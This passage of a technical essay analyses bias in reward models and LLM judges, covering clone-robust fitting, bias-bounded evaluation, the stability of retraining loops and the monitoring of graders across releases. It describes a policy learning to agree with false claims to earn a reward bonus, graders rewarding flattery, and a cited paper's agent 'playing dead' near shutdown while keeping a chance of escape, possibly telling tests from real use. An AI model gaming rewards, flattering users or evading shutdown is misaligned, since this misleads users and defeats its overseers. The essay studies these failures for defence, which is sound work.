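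This happens because the fit ranks answers by average win rate, so a duplicated answer counts twice in every other answer's average. Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats art 65% of the time and food 60% of the time, and art beats food 80% of the time.

| Description | Average win rate | With a second food answer | With both food answers at half weight |
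|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| Art | 57.5% | 65.0% | 57.5% |

Adding a second food description moves art from second place to first, although nobody has changed their mind.

The proposed repair weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Near-duplicates then split the weight that one of them would have had alone, as in the last column. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if people's rewards vary smoothly between similar answers.

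They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o mini wrote and then judged in the roles of three types of annotator. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after the team added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the rewards stayed about the same. The team designed this case to show the problem, so it does not show how often duplicates matter in practice.

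The repair requires a measure of similarity between answers and a definition of the space of possible answers. It would help a developer whose new comparisons contain many similar answers from one model. It does not correct a bias that raters share, since they would favour the flattering answer whatever weight it was given.

### What survives when the size of the bias is known

Some guarantees still hold if the developer knows a limit $B$ on how much the reward error can differ between two answers to the same prompt. For example, if the only error is a bonus of 0 to 0.5 points for agreement, then $B = 0.5$.

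Any two answers whose learned rewards differ by more than $B$ are then in the right order. The policy's shortfall is also limited. Since adding a constant to every answer's reward has no effect, the error $e$ can be centred so that it is never larger than $B/2$ in either direction. Let $\hat{J}$ now be the exact value under the learned reward, $J^*$ the value under the true one, and $\hat{\pi}$ and $\pi^*$ the policies that maximise them. Tang and colleagues note that for any policy, $\hat{J} - J^*$ equals the average of $e$ over that policy's answers. Therefore

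$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\big[J^*(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big]}_{\le\, B/2} + \underbrace{\big[\hat{J}(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\hat{\pi})\big]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{\big[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J^*(\hat{\pi})\big]}_{\le\, B/2} \;\le\; B$$

This limit does not include sampling and optimisation errors. Losses can come close to it. If a correction is truly worth 0.4 points more than agreement, a 0.5-point bonus for agreement makes a strongly optimised policy agree every time and lose 0.4 points of true reward.

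The ideal formula for training also gives an upper limit on how common a behaviour can become. Compared with training on the true reward, a reward error multiplies the odds of any behaviour by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. If training on the true reward would produce wrong agreement 5% of the time, the highest possible rates with $B = 0.5$ are as follows.

| $\beta$ | Highest possible rate of wrong agreement |
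|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 89% |

So a known limit on the error helps under mild optimisation but hardly at all under strong optimisation. If the developer also knows the direction of the error, they can keep the rate at or below 5% by subtracting the full 0.5 points from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. However, the policy may then agree less often than the true reward would justify.

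Label errors can sometimes be reversed exactly, as when raters flip a known share of their choices at random. For one model of corrupted labels, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves the proven bound on the policy's shortfall from order $n^{-1/4}$ to order $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. A one-sided shift of unknown size is harder to undo. If strain among raters adds between 0 and 5 percentage points to the supportive answer's share, a recorded 70% still shows a real preference for it, but a recorded 53% may not, because the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 53%.

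Several methods have guarantees that address errors other than bias. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. Neither condition requires the raters to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves a $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for best-of-N selection that scores each answer by the lower end of its confidence interval, but more comparisons narrow that interval around the biased value. Shapira and colleagues derived their amplification results for a reward model with unlimited data, so collecting more of the same comparisons would not prevent the amplification.

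Pessimism about the reward has a similar gap. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a rule for a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is to train on

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1.0. A more certain answer, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 1.46 and ranks higher. If a developer estimates $\sigma$ from the disagreement among several reward models, and all of them add half a point for agreement, the bonus does not increase $\sigma$, so the rule does not remove it.

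A valid $B$ is hard to find in practice. It has to hold for every answer the policy might write, but an audit measures averages over the answers it sampled. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores from such an audit are not always enough to identify what a correction will do. Averages can also hide large errors in opposite directions on different topics, as with triple spacing, and a developer who based $B$ on those averages would set it far too low.

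## What can be proved about judgements after deployment

An outside auditor usually can't see a judge's reward model, but can give the judge inputs and record its scores. This is enough to prove some limits on how much the scores change when someone reformats or rewords the same work. Other theorems give conditions under which a bias levels off over a series of releases instead of growing.

### A limit on how far reformatting moves a score

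Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, define a limit of this kind and call it average bias-boundedness. Let $D$ be a batch of work that a judge scores, and $D'$ the same batch after a random change that should not matter, such as a new layout for one answer. If $M$ gives the final scores, the condition is

$$\Pr\big[\,\|M(D)-M(D')\| > \tau\,\big] \le \delta$$

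The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the batch. For a single essay with $\tau = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5% of random changes may move the mark by more than 20 points.

To meet the condition, the auditor processes the judge's scores in four steps:

1. Have the judge score the batch and several randomly changed versions of it.
2. Calculate the root-mean-square change in the scores.
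3. Move every score towards a fixed central value, which shrinks all differences between scores by the same factor.
4. Add a little random noise to each score.

The proof uses the fact that a change exceeds $k$ times its root-mean-square size at most $1/k^2$ of the time. Suppose reformatting changes an essay's mark by a root-mean-square of 10 points. The method splits the 5% equally between large changes and noise, so it uses 63 points as the limit that changes exceed at most 2.5% of the time. Multiplying all differences by 0.25 reduces this limit to 16 points and leaves 4 of the permitted 20 points for noise, enough for a standard deviation of about 0.85. It also reduces a 200-point gap between marks to 50 points.

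The method borrows from differential privacy, a technique that protects people's data by adding random noise to published results. Differential privacy requires a minimum amount of noise, but the formula here sets a maximum, and any smaller amount also satisfies the condition. Adding independent noise to the two versions makes their scores differ more, so the guarantee comes from measuring the changes and shrinking the scores, not from the noise.

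Feuer and colleagues prove in an appendix that enough shrinking can achieve any $\tau$, but shrinking alone does not make decisions steadier. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and a new layout moves an essay's mark from 620 to 580. Shrinking every mark's distance from 600 to a quarter gives 605 and 595. The change has fallen from 40 points to 10, but the essay still passes in the old layout and fails in the new one.

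The team tested the method with four older judges, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. With $\delta = 0.01$, the processed scores correlated 61–99% with the original rankings, with most results above 80%. The abstract gives $\tau$ as 0.5, but the description of the experiments gives 0.05, a tenfold difference in strictness. The correlation measures how much of the judge's original ranking survived, not whether people would agree with that ranking.

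The biases tested included sensitivity to formatting and the part of a judge's overall verdict that its own scores on separate criteria could not explain. This unexplained part was large for one judge, a distilled DeepSeek model, whose criterion scores explained only 10% of the variation in its verdicts. It is less clear what the guarantee means for this second bias, because the theorem limits how much a judgement changes between two versions of an input, and this measure doesn't compare two versions.

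### Errors that cancel

The condition compares a judge's scores only with its own scores for another version of the same work. If the judge takes 60 points off every essay, the error disappears from the comparison:

$$\big(f(D) - 60\big) - \big(f(D') - 60\big) = f(D) - f(D')$$

Here $f$ stands for the scores the judge would give without that error. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal judgement as the one a particular judge would give without the unwanted influence, whether or not it is correct, so they make no claim about absolute accuracy.

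A bias that affects only some essays can cancel too. Suppose reward training has taught a grader to add 30 points when an essay agrees with the user's stated opinion. Changing the layout doesn't affect that agreement, so both versions get the extra points. The auditor would detect the bias by removing the user's opinion from some versions. The guarantee therefore depends on which changes the auditor included. It extends to an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured biases do, and nobody can check this for a bias they haven't found.

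The guarantee also applies only to one judge and one batch of work, so a new release needs new measurements. Even for the original judge, a small sample of changed versions may underestimate how much the scores move, and the true failure rate can then exceed $\delta$.

Some other guarantees refer to an outside standard. Feuer and colleagues compare their method with Trust or Escalate, a framework in which a judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge or declines to answer. Human-labelled examples set the confidence threshold, and the framework guarantees how often the verdicts given will match people's. It covers only comparisons between two answers, so it would not reveal that a grader takes 60 points off every essay, which leaves their order unchanged. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, puts a range around each score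 that contains the true judgement at a chosen rate. If a grader were 60 points harsher than people, the ranges would have to reach well above its marks, which would reveal the error. Neither method would reveal a bias that the labellers share, and both need new cases to resemble the labelled ones.

### Why text has no agreed measure of distance

Feuer and colleagues chose an average guarantee because a worst-case one would have to cover the most damaging change anyone could make, which might move a score across the whole scale. Protecting against that would leave almost no useful information in the scores. A worst-case guarantee also requires a definition of which inputs count as similar. For images, researchers can certify that a classifier's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Text has no equally natural measure, because adding "not" can reverse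 a sentence's meaning and a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word.

Another measure is the distance between two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the texts inside a language model. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. But each model has its own embeddings, so this distance depends on the model under test.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) shows how much a stability theorem has to assume. The paper examines whether an AI agent that accepts being shut down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. Its first theorem covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. If every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward shuts down within $N$ steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the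 best does so within $N+1$ steps.

Under the distance used in this theorem, two states are close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. The theorem also requires that no unsafe state be too close to a safe one. Without this requirement, an agent can "play dead" by entering a state that is almost identical to shutdown but has a small chance of escape. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, after which near-optimal agents never really shut down.

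A similar difficulty arises with an essay grader. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign are close on almost any measure, but they deserve different marks. A grader certified to give all nearby texts the same mark could not penalise the error.

The second theorem covers a fixed language model and measures distance between embeddings. It assumes that the model's output probabilities change at a limited rate as the embeddings change. For small enough changes, the chance of reaching a safe state then falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

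$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and $\lambda$ is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to run before it stops. For an agent that runs for about 100 steps, $\lambda$ is roughly 0.99. With one safe state, the factor is then 10,100, so the bound is useful only for changes smaller than about 0.0001. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect the problem to get worse with more capable models, because these can better distinguish tests from real use and so will represent the two with embeddings that are further apart.

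Retraining a judge would also change its embeddings, so a certificate for one release would not carry over to the next. Average bias-boundedness does not need a distance because the auditor chooses the changes, but it covers only changes like the ones chosen.

### When retraining settles down

As with the goblins, whether a bias grows or settles over several releases depends on how much of it each release passes on to the next. Let $b(t)$ be the average number of grade points by which release $t$ of a grader marks essays too generously. Suppose the developer trains each release on a mixture of marks, 80% from the previous release and 20% from people, and that these people are 0.25 points too generous. If training reproduces the average of the mixture, then

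$$b(t+1) = 0.8\,b(t) + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.8\,b(t) + 0.05$$

This has the general form $b(t+1) = a\,b(t) + c$, where $a$ is the share of the bias that carries over and $c$ is the new bias each round adds.

With $a = 0.8$, the process is a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. If two graders' biases differed by 1 point, their successors' biases would differ by 0.8 points after one release and 0.33 after five. Wherever the bias starts, it approaches $c/(1-a) = 0.25$. The process is therefore stable, but it would produce biased graders even if the first release were unbiased.

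A Lyapunov function can also prove stability. It assigns each state of a system a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. For this grader, the distance $|b - 0.25|$ is a Lyapunov function for a target bias of 0.25, because each release multiplies it by 0.8. No Lyapunov function can prove stability at zero bias, because an unbiased grader has a successor with a bias of 0.05.

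*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a Lyapunov function as hard work that takes skill and experience. Linear systems are an exception, because engineers have a standard method for them. A real training process has billions of parameters, and its effect on them is far from linear.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a similar result for language models that learn from a mixture of real text and their own output. If the share of real text stays fixed and each round of training fits its data perfectly, the model approaches the distribution of the real text. Hardt calls the part of the data that does not depend on the model a stable signal. In the grading example, the stable signal is the human marks, which are 0.25 points too generous.

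The speed of convergence depends on whether the developer keeps old data. If each round uses 20% fresh data and the rest comes from the latest model alone, 1.2% of the initial gap remains after 20 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all data in one growing pool, which starts with as much data as each round adds, 58% of the gap remains by Hardt's formula. A bias in the first model would therefore take far longer to disappear with the growing pool, even if the fresh marks were correct.

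A model that grades its own training answers can also converge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works (2026)* proves that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially over rounds of training. However, the reward in that proof is the model's own log-probability for an answer, so the result does not show that the answers are correct.

### Data that respond to the model

The marks in the grading example came partly from earlier releases. A deployed model can also affect its future training data by changing what people do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data generated by its use produces the same model.

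They prove that retraining is a contraction, and so converges to a single stable model, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If the condition or either assumption about the loss fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least a half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

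Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a stable model may not be the best one, even by the measure it is trained on. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If the forecast is $0.5 + \theta$, the chance is $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$. Retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error. That forecast is further from the true chance, which rises to 77%, but it makes the coin more predictable. They also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the model affects the data only weakly.

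Neither model accounts for whether more heads would be good. By the same reasoning, if flattery led users to expect more flattery, a flattering adviser could predict their ratings perfectly and be performatively stable.

Later results need weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a form of performative stability even when the model strongly affects its data. But the stable result is a random mixture of models, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments (2026)* points out that finding it can require very many deployments. That many deployments may be more practical for a recommendation system that updates continually than for a language model with a few major releases a year.

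### A condition for self-improving systems

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a contraction condition for systems that improve themselves over repeated cycles. They measure drift from the initial model's behaviour by combining changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the distribution of outputs. If $\Delta_t$ is the drift after $t$ cycles and $\mu$ is the average gain in quality per cycle, they assume that on average

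$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx L\,\Delta_t + L\,\mu$$

This is the grading recursion with $a = L$ and $c = L\mu$. If $L$ is below 1, drift settles at $L\mu/(1-L)$. If $L$ is 1 or more, the formula predicts instability unless something outside the loop corrects the drift.

The paper only sketches a proof of the condition, and the sketch assumes the recursion. The paper defines $L$ as a limit on how much drift can change for a given change in quality. It then uses the same $L$ as the share of drift that carries over to the next cycle, which does not follow from the definition. Without the recursion, the paper shows only that drift stays within a limit that rises with every cycle.

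In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Drift rose, then levelled off after three to five cycles. On coding tasks, quality rose by 0.123 on a scale from 0 to 1 over about seven cycles, and drift averaged 0.32. The recursion would settle at that level only if $L$ were about 0.95. Drift would then have covered only 23% of the distance to that level after five cycles, so the recursion seems to fit these results poorly.

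The improvements came from feeding comments back to the model in its prompts, not from retraining it, so the results are only indirect evidence about successive releases. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that they measure drift relative to the initial model. If that model was already biased, low drift means only that the bias has stayed about the same.

### Two processes that look alike

Suppose $a$ is 1.02 instead of 0.8, perhaps because training amplifies the inherited bias faster than fresh human marks dilute it. With $c = 0.0323$ and no bias at the start, the bias then grows without limit, or until every essay gets the top mark.

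| Release | Bias with $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.05$ | Bias with $a = 1.02$, $c = 0.0323$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Both processes reach 0.168 at release 5, and before then they never differ by more than 0.025. If an auditor measures each release on 100 anchor essays, and the errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.05, twice the largest difference between the processes. Even if the auditor knew that the process was one of these two, the best possible test on all five measurements would pick the wrong one about a third of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would take about 1,600 anchor essays per release.

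The auditor normally doesn't know $a$ or $c$ and has to estimate them. Hardt proves that two noise-free updates are enough, because $a$ is the second change in bias divided by the first. In the stable process the bias goes from 0 to 0.05 to 0.09, so $a = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. But if the auditor measures 0.045 and 0.095, errors of only 0.005, the estimate is 1.11 and the bias appears to grow without limit.

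Better measurements would not solve this if $a$ and $c$ change, and developers usually change the data, rewards and training method between releases. OpenAI, for example, removed a reward signal and filtered the training data partway through the goblin loop. Suppose $a$ stays at 0.8, but new instructions to raters increase $c$ from 0.05 to 0.06 before the second release. The bias goes from 0 to 0.05 to 0.10, which gives an estimate of exactly 1 for $a$. The same measurements can fit several processes, just as the same comparisons can fit several rewards.

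A weaker guarantee holds even with such changes. Hardt proves that if $a$ always stays below some fixed value less than 1, the influence of the first release fades. But the bias need not settle at a single value, because it keeps changing with $c$.

A developer can sometimes stop the growth without knowing $a$ exactly. In Hardt's model, a penalty on large predictions divides both $a$ and $c$ by the same number. Dividing them by 1.25 reduces $a$ from 1.02 to 0.82, and the bias then settles at 0.14. The penalty also shrinks the model's other predictions, so Hardt's claim is about the ranking of alternatives, not their absolute values. Ranking may be enough for a website that recommends videos, but an essay grader also has to give the right mark.

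### Monitoring without a model of the process

A developer can monitor the judge without estimating $a$ or $c$. The betting method that Li applies to anchor cases limits the chance of a false alarm without any assumption about how one release leads to the next. The developer can test every release and withdraw any that has shifted too far. This is more useful for day-to-day decisions than a contraction theorem whose conditions nobody can check.

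Monitoring does not prove that the process is stable. It detects a shift only after it has happened, and a long run without alarms does not guarantee that the next release, which may use a different reward, will be stable. The limit also applies only to false alarms, so a small shift may go undetected for a long time. Because the method looks for changes in the judge's original gap from the human labels, a grader that started 60 points too harsh can stay that way without triggering an alarm.

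The choice of baseline matters most when the bias grows slowly. In the process with $a = 1.02$, each release adds between 0.03 and 0.05 points. With 100 anchor essays and independent errors, the difference between two releases has a standard error of 0.07, so a developer who compares each release only with the previous one would probably dismiss every increase as noise. But the bias at release 20 is 11 standard errors higher than at the first release, so the developer should keep the first release's scores and compare every later release with them.

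The anchors also have to stay out of training. If a developer adjusts each release until its anchor scores look right, the grader can improve on the anchors while its bias on other essays continues to grow.
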